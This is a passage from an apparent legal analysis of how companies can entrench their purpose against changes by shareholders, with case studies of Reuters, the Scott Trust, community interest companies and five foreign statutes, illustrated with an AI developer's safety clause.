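The 2006 Act also gives bidders a right often called a squeeze-out. A bidder who offers to buy all the shares, and acquires at least 90% by value of those it bid for and 90% of the votes they carry, can compel the remaining holders to sell. In the 300-share company, the founders and investors hold 290 shares. If they all accept, the bidder has 96.7% and can buy the charity's ten shares at the offer price. The charity has six weeks to ask a court to block the purchase, but courts are reluctant to do so when nearly everyone else has accepted.

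The Act applies the 90% test to each class of shares separately. If the charity held a special share in a class of its own, which costs almost nothing to create, the bidder could not reach 90% of that class without the charity's agreement.

A separate class of share also helps a guardian in a takeover by scheme of arrangement. A guardian with ordinary shares votes alongside the other ordinary shareholders and can be outvoted, but a scheme cannot take a separate class's share without that class's consent. Buyers who use schemes take care to end up with every share. In the 2021 takeover described in the High Court's *In the Matter of Charles Stanley Group plc*, for example, the company changed its articles so that shares it issued to employees after the cut-off would pass automatically to the buyer for the same price.

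The sellers bear the cost of exempting a guardian's share, because a buyer who wants complete control will offer less for a company with a shareholder it cannot remove, or will look for another company.

### Insolvency

The protection is weakest when the company runs out of money. An administrator, the insolvency practitioner who takes over a failing company, acts mainly for its creditors and can sell the business under powers from insolvency law. The articles do not require the administrator to find a buyer who shares the company's purpose. Section 193 also removes the need for members to approve large property sales to the company's directors. The founders could therefore buy the business back through a new company without that purpose in its articles.

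Since 2021, an administrator has needed either the creditors' approval or a report from an independent evaluator to make an early sale to people connected with the company. Neither the creditors nor the evaluator has to consider the company's purpose. A member can ask the court to intervene if the administrator is unfairly harming its interests, but a guardian with no claim on the proceeds would struggle to show harm. Administrators can also propose a restructuring plan, as they did in *In re Amicus Finance plc* (2021), reported by ICLR.

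No article can close this gap. The guardian would have to own something the business needs, such as its name, patents or core code, and license it to the company on conditions. The guardian should own it from the beginning, because courts refuse to enforce a clause that takes an asset away from a company when it becomes insolvent. The company would then have less to offer lenders as security, which may make insolvency more likely.

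### Narrow readings

Directors can also leave the article, the business and the guardian in place and decide that the rule does not apply. They must follow the company's constitution, but if it says only that the company exists "to benefit the public", they could defend almost any product as a benefit, and a judge would be reluctant to replace their opinion with a different one.

Who can sue to enforce an article depends on its wording. A member can enforce its own rights under the articles, but Roach notes in *Chapter 3 interactive key cases* that outsiders cannot. In the standard example, a company's solicitor relied on the articles to prevent his removal and lost. A 1999 Act that lets third parties enforce some contracts does not apply to the articles. A charity named as guardian therefore needs either a share or a separate contract with the company.

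Even a member may have trouble enforcing a vague purpose. If the directors have misjudged what it requires, the claim usually belongs to the company, so a member needs the court's permission to bring it, and the other shareholders may be able to forgive the breach by a simple majority. A member is better placed if the company has bypassed a required vote or consent. *Competing Interests and Conflicting Principles* (1986), a law review article on altering articles, cites the rule that an individual member may sue over a step that the company could validly take only by a special majority.

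A drafter should turn as much of the purpose as possible into specific acts that need the guardian's consent. "The company will not sell weapons without the charity's agreement" is much easier to enforce than "the company will promote peace". The guardian also needs a right to information, since it cannot object to a sale it has not heard about. Specific rules become outdated, however, because a list written this year will omit products that nobody has yet invented. One compromise is to let the guardian or an independent expert decide whether a new activity falls within the rule, but this gives whoever decides a good deal of power over the business.

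### Why UK law has no eternity clause

An ordinary company cannot make an article permanent, because no article can override section 22(3). Legislation can override it, as it did for the Scottish bank, but even then a special resolution and a vote in Parliament can still change the protected terms.

The argument for letting all the members together change an entrenched article is that past owners should not bind current ones. The founders may be dead or have sold their shares by the time a rule causes trouble, and a permanent rule could trap money and staff in a purpose that has become pointless or impossible. If all the current members want a change, no owner is overruled. The courts have long taken this view of companies. In a case reported in 1983 that the Privy Council discussed in *Ciban*, the defendants argued that shareholders acting together could take foolish risks through their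 company, just as "an individual can act like a fool provided he keeps within the law". A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed that the company was bound by what all its shareholders had approved.

The objection to letting today's owners delete the rule is that they chose to buy shares in a company with the rule on its public register, and probably paid less because of it. Deleting it would let them keep the discount without the restriction. Other people may have relied on the rule, such as employees who accepted lower pay or donors who gave money, but section 22(3) gives these people no say. By contrast, when the High Court considered Credo Care's scheme, it took into account that nobody had funded the company because of its not-for-profit rule.

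The argument for letting owners decide is convincing when a rule protects them only from one another, such as a family's right to appoint a director, but much weaker when outsiders have relied on the rule. Parliament could have let companies adopt a rule that only a court could lift, after hearing from those outsiders. Companies with unalterable clauses from before October 2009 are already in roughly that position. Founders who want a lasting rule today have to rely on at least one member always refusing to agree to change it.

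## British companies that give a guardian the last word

Different kinds of guardian have held this power of refusal in British companies. The news agency Reuters gave a single share to a company run by trustees. The owner of the *Guardian* newspaper made its trustees the only shareholders. In a community interest company, a form of company for social enterprises, a public official has to approve any change of purpose.

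### How a special share works

A special share is the only share in its class, so its holder alone can consent to a change in its rights. It typically costs £1 and pays no dividend, and the articles list the decisions that need the holder's consent.

The drafter has to define what counts as varying the holder's rights, because the courts have read that phrase narrowly. The articles of Network Rail (2018), the company that runs most of Britain's railway tracks, do this by listing the protected provisions. Network Rail has no shares, so its special rights belong to a "Special Member", the Transport Secretary. About 20 listed articles protect those rights, and any amendment that removes one of them or alters its effect needs the minister's prior written consent. The list includes the article that contains it, so the veto also protects itself. The directors must also use the company's votes in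 certain subsidiaries to protect matching provisions there, and a director the minister appoints may tell the minister what happens on the board.

Network Rail used to have other members, but the minister is now the only one, so there are no other members to veto. Several articles on a second protected list contain only the word "Deleted". The drafting is still a good model for a company with outside shareholders.

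In *Cumbrian Newspapers*, a local newspaper publisher kept its class rights even though it held no separate class of share. It had taken 10.67% of the shares in the owner of another paper and agreed to close a competing title. In return it received special rights, partly to make it hard for an outsider to take over the other paper. They included the first chance to buy other members' shares and, as long as it held 10%, the power to appoint a director.

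ICLR's *Cumbrian Newspapers Group Ltd v Cumberland & Westmorland Herald* records that the publisher's rights were not attached to particular shares, but the judge protected them as class rights because the publisher held them as a member. A right that the articles give to someone in another role, such as the company's solicitor, is not a class right. The publisher could appoint a director only while it held at least 10% of the shares, so a large enough share issue could have ended that right. A guardian is safer if it needs to hold only one share to keep its rights.

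Extra votes can have the same effect as a veto, as they did in *Bushell v Faith*, where an article tripled a director's votes on his own removal. Lord Reid, in a passage quoted in Legal Guide's *Termination of Office*, called the article "obviously designed to evade" the statute but upheld it "with some reluctance".

A fixed multiple of votes gives its holder less power as the company issues more shares, so the articles can instead entitle the holder of the special share to cast enough votes to decide the result, as Reuters' articles did. If the other shareholders cast 900 votes for a special resolution, the holder needs 301 votes to defeat it, which leaves the resolution just under the 75% it needs to pass. If they cast 900 votes against one, the holder needs 2,700 to pass it.

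### The Reuters Founders Share

Newspapers owned Reuters for much of the twentieth century, and in 1941 they agreed a set of Trust Principles to keep it independent. In 1984 Reuters sold shares to the public in London and New York, which would have let anyone with enough money buy control. *Trust Principles guardians add merger lawyer to board* (2013), published on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, recounts that the directors and shareholders responded by forming a new company, Reuters Founders Share Company Limited, to hold a single Founders Share in Reuters.

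Thomson Reuters, as the business is now called, still publishes five principles. The first is that the company must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The others require it to preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias, to supply reliable news, to consider interests beyond the media, and to keep developing its services to remain a leader in its field.

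Two provisions in the 1984 articles gave the first principle legal force. One barred any person from holding 15% or more of the ordinary shares. The other gave the Founders Share a variable number of votes, so the guardian could always outvote an attempt to change the articles that protected the principles. If somebody gained or sought control of 30% of the votes, the guardian could cast enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution.

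The drafting was clever because the rules depended on facts that anyone could check. To use its votes, the guardian had to show how many shares a bidder controlled, not that the bidder would slant the news. The principles about bias and integrity had no comparable trigger. The guardian's directors, known as trustees, have a duty to ensure compliance with those principles only "to the extent possible".

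Thomson Reuters' shareholders do not choose the trustees. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, there must be 14 to 18 trustees, appointed by the guardian's board from candidates proposed by a nomination committee, whose members have included judges of the European Court of Human Rights. When the chairman, Kim Williams, retired, the board chose one of its own directors, Stephen Toope, to succeed him, as Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January. This system keeps investors from packing the guardian's board, but it also means no outsider can replace trustees who are failing to do their job. The trustees need to meet only twice a year, and they learn much of what they know from reports and meetings with senior managers.

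### The Thomson takeover

In May 2007 the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian publisher of legal and financial information, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined group, more than three times the limit in Reuters's articles.

The guardian could have stopped the deal, but its trustees approved Woodbridge as an exception to the limit, and the takeover closed in April 2008. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company was too weak to survive on its own. In return, the principles would cover the whole combined group, the guardian would hold a Founders Share in it, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes in support of the principles.

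The trustees had a reasonable case for approving the merger with Thomson. The fifth principle required them to keep Reuters among the leading companies in its industry, and the merger would help it compete with Bloomberg. But Reuters had returned to profit after a large loss in 2002, so it was not facing collapse without the takeover. The trustees also gave up the one principle that left no room for interpretation. They cannot easily restore it, because the guardian has no simple way to make a majority owner sell once it has approved one.

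Thomson Reuters once had two parent companies, one British and one Canadian. In 2009 it proposed to keep only the Canadian one and replace the British company's shares with Canadian ones. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) quotes a message to staff saying that the group's guardian would support the change because it would "in no way diminish" the group's commitment to the principles. The guardian is still a UK company, number 01812511 on Companies House's *Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company Limited* page. But the share it holds is now in a company governed by Ontario law, so the UK's rules on entrenched articles no longer protect it.

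The 15% limit still applies to any shareholder the guardian has not approved, and the guardian can cast enough votes to cancel the influence of one who reaches it. Woodbridge has increased its stake to about 70%. The wording of the first principle has not changed, although a family now controls the company. In practice, the Founders Share now protects Thomson Reuters from a new owner the trustees dislike, if the family ever sells.

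The extra votes depend on who holds shares in Thomson Reuters, so they are of little use when it sells part of its business. In 2018 it sold a majority of its financial-data division, which had been the largest part of the old Reuters, to investors led by Blackstone. The buyers agreed to pay for Reuters news for 30 years, so the news agency's income from that business now depends on a contract.

### The Scott Trust

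The *Guardian* has no outside shareholders to restrain. *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE* (Forgan, 2011), given to the Leveson Inquiry into press standards, explains how this arrangement began. C. P. Scott, the paper's editor for 57 years and later its owner, died shortly before his son Edward, and the family faced death duties. In 1936 another son, John, gave up the family's financial interest and put his shares into a trust. The deed required the trustees to run the business "as nearly as may be" on the same principles as before.

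The trust lasted until 2008, when its nine trustees decided to replace it with a company, the Scott Trust Limited. They gave two reasons in a statement that appears in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008). The first was that a trust that is not a charity has a limited life, whereas a company can continue indefinitely. The second was a "hypothetical risk" that a change to inheritance tax could threaten the paper's independence.

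The new company must secure the "financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity", according to its governance framework (Scott Trust, 2025). Its secondary aim is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism, as far as this is consistent with its main purpose. It cannot pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose. The trustees said in 2008 that the core purpose "cannot be altered or amended", and Forgan, who chaired the company, repeated this to the inquiry.

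That could be true of a company formed in 2008, when unalterable clauses in the memorandum were still possible. But the Companies Act 1985 expressly let members change a statement of objects by special resolution. The legal protection for the Scott Trust's purpose therefore depends on whether the purpose also appears in a separate clause that was unalterable in 2008. If it does, the shareholders would need a court's help to delete that clause, as Credo Care did.

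If it does not, the members could easily agree, because there are only five of them. According to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), five directors hold the 1,000 shares equally, with no right to benefit from them. A director who leaves the board must immediately pass the shares to another director. The members are therefore also directors, and the company has no separate guardian who could refuse them.

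Shareholders have no financial reason to vote to abandon the purpose, because they could not take a dividend or sell their shares at a profit. The articles also require 75% of the directors to approve a sale of the whole *Guardian* or a significant part of it, a merger, or a material change to its business model. The board had 12 directors in 2025, so nine had to agree and four could block any of these decisions.

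The directors choose their successors, and Forgan said each appointment needed a 75% majority. Most serve five years and can serve another five. The board appoints a *Guardian* journalist to one seat after an advisory staff vote, and the editor-in-chief has another. The board can dismiss the editor. Forgan described this as its only real disciplinary power, and she thought this limit discouraged the directors from interfering in smaller matters.

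The Scott Trust's endowment protects the *Guardian*'s purpose as much as the company's articles do. The endowment was worth £1,246 million in March 2025, and the newspaper business used £24.3 million of cash that year, about 2% of the fund. The *Guardian* therefore doesn't need an investor who might ask it to give up its purpose. Few companies that want to protect a mission start with an endowment of that size, and an AI developer that needs billions of pounds for computing would use it up quickly.

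### The sale of the *Observer*

The *Guardian*'s parent company bought the *Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, in 1993. Forgan told the Leveson Inquiry that the two papers had the same values but that the *Observer* lacked "the specific injunction to perpetuity". This difference became important thirteen years after that testimony, when the Scott Trust considered selling the *Observer* to Tortoise Media, a much younger company that was losing money.

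Journalists at both papers objected to the sale. Members of the National Union of Journalists passed a motion calling it a "betrayal" of the Scott Trust's commitment to the *Observer*, and 93% of those who voted supported a strike (Printweek, *£25m investment planned*). They stopped work for two days in December 2024. Soon after the strike ended, Ole Jacob Sunde, the chair of the Scott Trust, told staff by email that the deal met the Trust's criteria and that the Trust had approved the sale in principle (Phillips 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*). The union branch said it was "outraged" that the trustees had made the decision while its members were on strike (London Freelance, *Guardian and Observer NUJ branch statement*).

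The sale closed on 22 April 2025. The Scott Trust received cash and shares and also invested in Tortoise, leaving it with 9% of the company and a seat on its board. Tortoise undertook to protect the *Observer*'s editorial independence and to honour the Trust's values in its editorial code. A 9% shareholder cannot block a special resolution on its own, so the protection depends on these undertakings and on the Scott Trust's willingness to enforce them.

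The directors had the stronger legal argument. The core purpose names only the *Guardian*, and the *Annual Report* justifies the sale by saying that the two titles faced different challenges and needed different solutions. The union could cite the secondary purpose, promoting liberal journalism, but the directors could answer that new investment would serve it better. The journalists were relying on a broader commitment than the company's stated purpose contained. They were not members of the company, so they had no vote on the sale and no obvious right to challenge it in court.

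In January 2026 the chair described the ownership structure as a "structural guarantee of independence, not just a claim" (Scott Trust, 2026). The guarantee holds against a hostile buyer, since nobody can buy the shares. It is weaker against the directors' own decisions, because they decide what independence requires and nobody outside the board can overrule them.

### Community interest companies

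The guardian of a community interest company is the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, an official appointed by a government minister rather than by the company's founders or members. Parliament created this form of company in 2004 for businesses that trade for the benefit of a community. To qualify, a company must satisfy the Regulator that a reasonable person might consider its activities beneficial to the community.

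The law requires every such company to have an asset lock, which stops its owners from taking its property for themselves. The *Articles of Association* of IPSO (2019), the body that handles complaints against most British newspapers, contain a typical one. The company must not transfer assets for less than they are worth ("other than for full consideration"). It may make exceptions for transfers that benefit the community and for transfers to another body with an asset lock, though the regulator must consent if the articles do not name that body.

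Suppose a community interest company owns software worth £10 million. Its asset lock prevents it from selling the software to its founders for £1 million, but it can sell the software to an ordinary company for £10 million, because the lock then applies to the money. Since the lock protects only the software's value for the community, a founder who cares who controls the software needs a separate rule about selling it.

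The lock also limits what investors can earn. A community interest company that issues shares can pay no more than 35% of its distributable profits in dividends. If the company closes, shareholders get back no more than they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another body with an asset lock. These limits suit a small social enterprise far better than a company that hopes to raise large sums of venture capital.

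To change its objects, a community interest company must pass a special resolution and file it along with a statement of how the new activities will benefit the community. The change takes effect only if the regulator approves it. Even a unanimous vote of the members cannot remove this requirement, because it comes from legislation and not from the company's articles. The members cannot turn the business into an ordinary company either. Apart from closing down, a community interest company can give up its status only by becoming a charity or a community benefit society, a type of mutual organisation with a social purpose.

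The regulator is harder to bypass than a private guardian, but its test is broad, because it considers whether the new objects would benefit a community and they need not resemble the old ones. A company set up to test AI models for dangerous behaviour could switch to running leisure centres if its members and the regulator agreed.

Similarly, charitable companies in England and Wales cannot change their purposes without the Charity Commission's prior written consent. The Commission must consider the original purposes and whether the new ones are similar, which makes it harder for a charity to move into unrelated work.

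### Who appoints the guardian, and whether it can give way

| | Reuters' guardian | Scott Trust directors | Regulator of Community Interest Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The guardian's own board, from a committee's nominees | The existing directors | A government minister |
| What can they block? | Changes to the protected articles, and control by anyone with 15% or more | A sale, merger or major change at the *Guardian*, if more than a quarter of them object | A change of objects, and cheap transfers of assets to most outsiders |
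| Can they waive the rule? | Yes, as they did for Woodbridge | They say the core purpose is unalterable, but they decide what it requires | They can approve new objects but cannot lift the asset lock |

How a guardian is appointed affects which pressures it is likely to give in to. Reuters' trustees did not depend on shareholders for their seats, yet they accepted a shareholder's offer because they worried about the company's commercial future. The Scott Trust's directors face no bidder, but they both own the business and judge whether it is keeping to its purpose. The regulator has no stake in any company's success, but it depends on the government, which could appoint someone less strict or ask Parliament to change the law.

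A founder cannot prevent waivers just by drafting the special share more tightly, because the share's holder can always agree to a change in its own rights. Network Rail's Special Member can also give up its rights "permanently and irrevocably" by sending the company a written notice. It is better to leave out a clause like that and restrict the guardian through its own constitution. If the guardian is a charity, for example, its trustees must use the veto to further the charity's purposes, and the Charity Commission can investigate if they do not.

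The founder could also issue special shares to two guardians with different appointers and require both to consent. Thomson would then have had to persuade a second group of trustees, who might have asked for more than a promise about how Woodbridge would vote. However, either guardian could block a rescue that the company badly needed.

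## Five other countries' statutes

In Britain, section 22 lets the members delete any entrenched article if they all agree, so founders who want an article to be permanent need a member who will always refuse. Australia, India, Singapore, the Netherlands and South Africa also let a company make some of its rules harder to change. Their statutes differ on whether a company can forbid a change altogether and on who can later lift the prohibition.

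Suppose an AI developer's members have 1,000 votes between them, and clause 4 of its constitution requires it to publish a safety policy and keep to it. Members with 990 votes want to delete the clause, and one member, who has the other ten, refuses. If nothing protected clause 4, the 990 votes would be enough to delete it in all five countries. But the founders added a clause 5, which reads "Clause 4 may not be amended". That sentence probably has no effect in Australia, but in South Africa a slightly longer version could prevent amendment even by a unanimous vote.

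### Australia

Australian companies, like British ones, change their constitutions by special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes cast. Section 136 of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII) lets a constitution add a "further requirement", and a resolution to change the constitution then has no effect until the company has met that requirement. *How to amend a company constitution*, a guide by the law firm LegalVision, gives the example of approval by a specific shareholder. A larger majority or an outside body's consent would presumably qualify too.

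Clause 5 fits this rule badly. It bans a change without naming any step that would make the change valid, so it is hard to call it a requirement. A court would probably apply the general power to change any provision by special resolution, and the 990 votes could then delete both clauses. The founders should have written that members may amend clause 4 only with the written consent of the member who holds the ten votes, because the 990 votes could not then change it alone.

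The consent rule would also cover changes to itself. Under section 136(4), an Australian company can change a further requirement only by complying with it, unless its constitution provides otherwise. British articles have this protection only if the drafter writes it in.

Australia's section 136 has no equivalent of the British rule that all the members together can override an entrenched article. If the right to consent belongs to a charity with no shares, even a unanimous vote of the members is only a special resolution, and on the wording of section 136(3) it has no effect until the charity agrees. An Australian company may therefore be able to give an outsider a veto that its members cannot remove, which a British company cannot do. The charity is not a party to the constitution, so it would need a friendly member or director to enforce the veto.

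Under section 233, which deals with oppression of members, a court can still order a company to adopt or change a constitution, and the company may then need the court's permission to alter it.

Outsiders may not find out about a locked clause. A public company must send the regulator a copy of any change to its constitution within 14 days, but most proprietary companies, the Australian form of private company, have no such duty. A constitution can restrict a company's activities through an objects clause, according to *Company Constitutions*, a guide from the institute of company directors (AICD). Even a buyer who knows about such a restriction is fairly safe, since under section 125 of the Act a deal is not invalid merely because it goes beyond the company's objects.

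### India

India's *Companies Act 2013* follows the UK wording closely. Section 5(3) lets a company require conditions or procedures "more restrictive" than those for a special resolution before members can alter specified articles. Aditi Sharma, writing on minority shareholders' rights, suggests that India may have borrowed the idea from the UK, and notes that India's previous Act, of 1956, had no such rule.

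Clause 5 fails in India for much the same reason as in Australia. It sets no condition that anyone could meet. The legal education site iPleaders distinguishes conditional entrenchment, which the 2013 Act allows, from absolute entrenchment, which the Act does not provide for. The 990 votes could probably delete clause 4, but not if the articles required the ten-vote member's consent.

India's private companies are subject to the rule in section 22(2) that British ministers shelved. Under India's section 5(4), all the members must agree to entrench an article after formation. A public company, which may have thousands of shareholders, needs only a special resolution.

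This is practical, but it leaves small investors in public companies as exposed as they are in Britain. The distinction between private and public companies is also easy to exploit, because a private company with at least seven members can become public by special resolution. A majority that couldn't get every member to agree could convert the company first and entrench the rule afterwards.

*Section 5(5) in The Companies Act, 2013* (Indian Kanoon, 2013) requires a company to notify the registrar of any entrenched provision, whether adopted at formation or later. Anyone checking the company can therefore find out that the provision exists.

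It is debatable whether India protects a clause better than Australia. India requires notice and, in private companies, the agreement of all members to introduce the clause. But section 5 has no rule that an entrenching article is itself entrenched, so an Indian drafter must write that in. Like the Australian section, it also has no rule on whether all the members can override a condition that depends on an outsider. India's company law tribunal can also order a change to the articles when it finds that the majority has oppressed other members.

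### Singapore

In Singapore, clause 5 works as the founders intended. Section 26A of the Companies Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Power to entrench provisions of constitution of company*, defines an "entrenching provision" to include one that prevents other provisions from being altered in the way the Act allows. The definition also covers provisions that require a majority above 75% or impose some other condition on alteration. A company can include any of these when it is formed. Afterwards, it can insert, alter or remove one only if all its members agree.

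The 990 votes are therefore not enough to remove clause 5, or to change clause 4 while clause 5 stands. The remaining member can prevent both by withholding its agreement, even if it holds only one share and does not vote or attend a meeting.

Section 26A's unanimity requirement, however, protects the entrenching provision, here clause 5, and not the safety clause itself, clause 4. If clause 5 had instead let members amend clause 4 with 95% of the votes, the 990 votes, which are 99% of the total, would have been enough to delete the safety clause, leaving clause 5 in place with nothing to protect. Founders who set a percentage threshold in Britain face the same risk.

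As in Britain, an outside guardian needs at least one share, because otherwise all the members could agree to remove clause 5 without the guardian's consent.

Singapore also once had unalterable provisions, but unlike the UK, it did not preserve them. Section 26(1B), in LawPlayer's *General provisions as to alteration of constitution*, lets the members of a company unanimously change a provision that was unalterable immediately before 1 April 2004. A rule that a founder made permanent in 1990 therefore lost that status without the founder's consent.

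The unanimity rule could also cause the difficulty that held up section 22(2) in Britain, since an ordinary article on class rights might count as an entrenching provision. From 6 May 2026, Singapore's Companies Act specifies the approval that a company needs to vary class rights, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Companies Act Revised on 6 May 2026 to Protect Shareholders* (2026). The law firm's list of key changes does not include section 26A.

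### The Netherlands

Of the five countries, the Netherlands has the weakest default protection for a company's articles, but its law allows one of the strongest locks. Dutch companies take two main forms: the NV, which can list its shares on a stock exchange, and the BV, which is usually private. In both, shareholders pass resolutions by more than half of the votes cast unless the law or the articles require more (Cremers, Kersten and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2025*, 2025). That default also applies to changes to the articles. A Dutch founder with 40% of the votes therefore has no automatic veto over such changes, although the same stake would block a special resolution in the UK.

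Dutch companies can raise the threshold for amending their articles. Under article 121 of Book 2 of the Civil Code, which applies to the NV, and the matching article 231 for the BV, a company's articles can limit or exclude the power to amend a provision. If they exclude it, shareholders can still amend the provision by a unanimous vote at a meeting where the whole issued capital is represented. A clause that limits amendment can be changed only by meeting the same limit, and a clause that excludes amendment can be changed only by the same unanimous vote.

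Clause 5 is an exclusion, so the 990 votes are not enough. The last of the ten members can block the change by voting against it. Staying at home also blocks it, because part of the capital is then missing from the meeting. Attending and abstaining is the only risky choice, because Dutch law generally counts votes cast and a majority could argue that nobody had voted against the change.

A guardian in a BV also needs shares that carry votes. Cremers and colleagues point out that every shareholder in an NV has at least one vote, while a BV can issue non-voting shares. Dutch law excludes non-voting shares when measuring how much of the capital is represented, so a guardian with only such shares could not stop the meeting.

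A quorum requirement may not be enough to protect a clause. Suppose the founders had let members amend clause 4 only at a meeting where 95% of the capital was represented. If too few shareholders attend, Article 120 allows the company to call a second meeting, which can take the decision however few attend, unless the articles rule this out. *Boek 2 BW aangepast door Voorontwerp Modernisering NV-Recht en evenwichtiger man/vrouw verhouding* (2020), a marked-up text of the Code by the Dutch law firm Stibbe, contains this provision. Under the same text, an NV with 100 or more shares that departs from the normal link between votes and capital may not, in general, give any one shareholder more than six votes, so the weighted votes that succeeded in *Bushell v Faith* would be hard to use.

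If the holders of the 990 votes went ahead anyway, they would need a notary, because a Dutch company can amend its articles only by notarial deed. The objecting member could also go to court. *Rechtspersonen* (Bulten and Nowak, 2026) reprints the general rules on legal persons as they stood on 1 August 2026. Under those rules, a resolution that conflicts with the articles is void. A resolution that breaks the rules on how the company makes decisions is valid until a court annuls it, and the right to seek annulment lapses after a year. An objector who is unsure which rule applies would be safer suing within the year.

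Article 15 gives that right to anyone with a reasonable interest in the company's compliance, not only shareholders, so an employee or a charity could at least try to use it. In the UK, by contrast, an outsider has no claim under the articles. A general worry about AI safety might well not count as a reasonable interest under Article 15.

Dutch judges have more discretion than British judges to set a lock aside. Under article 8, a rule in the articles does not apply if, in the circumstances, applying it would be unacceptable by standards of reasonableness and fairness. If clause 4 obliged the company to follow a policy approved by an institute that had since closed, a court could let the company ignore the part that had become impossible, and perhaps also refuse to let one shareholder block a repair. The standard is demanding, and a majority that merely found safety work expensive would have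 a poor case. The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a specialist company court, can also order a temporary departure from the articles after an inquiry has found mismanagement.

Converting the company into a different legal form doesn't avoid the lock. Article 18 requires nine-tenths of the votes cast for most conversions, which the 990 votes exceed, but the resolution must also meet the requirements for changing the articles.

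The Dutch form closest to a permanent lock is the foundation, or *stichting*, which has a board and a purpose but no members. Founders could make one the guardian and give it shares in the developer. A foundation can convert into a company only with a court's authorisation. After that, its articles must still require a court's permission to spend the assets it held before the conversion, or the income from them, on anything but the original purpose. Those assets would include the shares.

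### South Africa: ring-fenced companies

South African law lets companies entrench provisions more strongly than the law of the other four countries does. Under the old *Companies Act, 1973* (Acts Online), members could change a special condition in a company's memorandum by special resolution "unless prohibited by the condition itself". The 2008 Act, most of which took effect in May 2011, still allows such prohibitions and adds a warning to outsiders.

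In South Africa, a company's constitution is its memorandum of incorporation. Section 15(2) of the *Companies Act, 2008* (Acts Online text) gives companies two ways to entrench provisions. Paragraph (b) allows "restrictive conditions" on the company, together with extra requirements for amending them, such as a lender's consent. Paragraph (c) allows the memorandum to "prohibit the amendment of any particular provision". The founders' clause 5 is a paragraph (c) prohibition almost word for word.

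A company with either kind of provision must disclose it publicly. Section 11(3)(b) requires the company to put "(RF)", for "ring fenced", after its name. Section 13(3) requires the notice it files on formation to contain a prominent statement drawing attention to each such provision and where to find it. A company that adds a provision of this kind later must make the same statement in its notice of amendment. The developer in the example would be called something like Example AI (RF) Limited.

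The "(RF)" label has legal consequences for people who deal with the company. South African law used to presume that outsiders knew everything in a company's registered documents. The 2008 Act abolished that presumption in general but kept an exception. *Practice Note 4 of 2012* (2013), from the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC), which keeps the register of companies, explains the exception. A restriction in the memorandum binds an outsider only if the company's name includes "(RF)" and its filed notice draws attention to the provision. If the company has done both, the law treats the outsider as knowing about the restriction, even if they never read it.

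This closes the gap that section 40 leaves in British law. Someone who buys the main business of a ring-fenced company despite a clause forbidding the sale cannot claim to have been unaware of the clause. Locke (2016), in *The Legislative Framework Determining Capacity and Representation of a Company*, concludes that a properly drafted ring fence also defeats several other defences, including the Turquand rule, under which outsiders may assume that a company has followed its own internal procedures.

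The practice note tries to settle companies' uncertainty about when to use the label. CIPC wants "(RF)" where the memorandum limits the company's purpose or powers, adds requirements for amending such a limit, or prohibits an amendment. It does not want the label for a purely procedural requirement, such as a special resolution for a decision that would not normally need one. Non-profit companies must also use it if they have a lock, but not for the restrictions the Act imposes on all of them.

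CIPC suggests in its note that a company need not warn anybody about a limit that doesn't affect third parties, but section 11(3)(b) of the Act contains no such exception. A safety clause could affect customers and lenders in any case, so a cautious drafter would use the label.

#### What companies use ring fences for

Lenders are the main users of these provisions. A bank that wants to raise money against its home loans can sell them to a new company, which pays for them by issuing bonds. The bondholders rely on those loans for repayment, so they don't want the company to start another business or borrow from anyone else. Locke explains that such special purpose companies have to be ring-fenced. The memorandum limits the company to its one purpose, and either prohibits any change to that limit or allows a change only with the approval of someone like the bondholders' trustee.

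Ring fences also support South Africa's policy of Black economic empowerment, which aims to widen Black ownership of businesses. An established company that sells shares to Black investors can lose part of the official credit for the deal if the investors later sell them. *When and how to use a 'ring fenced' company in B-BBEE transactions* (2024), a note by the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, recommends putting restrictions in the memorandum of the investors' own company, such as requiring it to remain wholly Black-owned or to get written consent before selling its shares. The telecoms group MTN used such a company, MTN Zakhele Futhi (RF) Limited.

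Mine owners can ask their mining contractors for similar terms. According to the law firm, a contractor's memorandum might require it to get the mine owner's consent before changing its main business, selling essential machinery or paying out its capital.

In all these cases, somebody with money at stake watches the company and can go to court, and the restriction is usually no longer needed once the debt is repaid or the contract ends. A public safety policy has no natural enforcer or end date. Section 15(6) makes the memorandum binding between the company, its shareholders, its directors and certain officers. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr notes that shareholders, directors and certain senior officers can ask the High Court to stop the company from acting inconsistently with a restrictive condition, so the member with ten votes could sue. A safety charity would again need a share or a seat on the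 board to do so.

#### Whether anyone can delete the prohibition

The Act has no rule that a clause prohibiting amendments also protects itself. If clause 5 covers only clause 4, a majority could try to delete clause 5 and then amend clause 4, as in Britain. An opponent could argue that allowing this would make paragraph (c) pointless, but the founders can avoid the dispute by writing "Neither clause 4 nor this clause may be amended". Paragraph (c) appears to allow this wording, because clause 5 is as much a "particular provision" as clause 4.

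With that wording, the 990 votes are not enough, and on the face of the Act all 1,000 would not be either. South Africa has no equivalent of the UK's section 22(3), Singapore's section 26A(2) or the Dutch unanimous vote. Informal unanimous agreement should not help, because it can do only what a general meeting could. The prohibition should also prevent the members from adopting a whole new memorandum that omits both clauses, because section 16(5) treats a complete replacement as a form of amendment. A separate agreement among the shareholders to ignore clause 4 would be void, because section 15(7) requires such agreements to be consistent with the memorandum.

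A court can probably still remove the clause. Section 16(1)(a), as Acts Online reproduces it, allows a company to amend its memorandum to comply with a court order, and the board makes the change without a special resolution. Such an order usually follows a claim under section 163, which lets a shareholder or director complain of oppressive or unfairly prejudicial conduct and lets the court direct the company to amend its memorandum.

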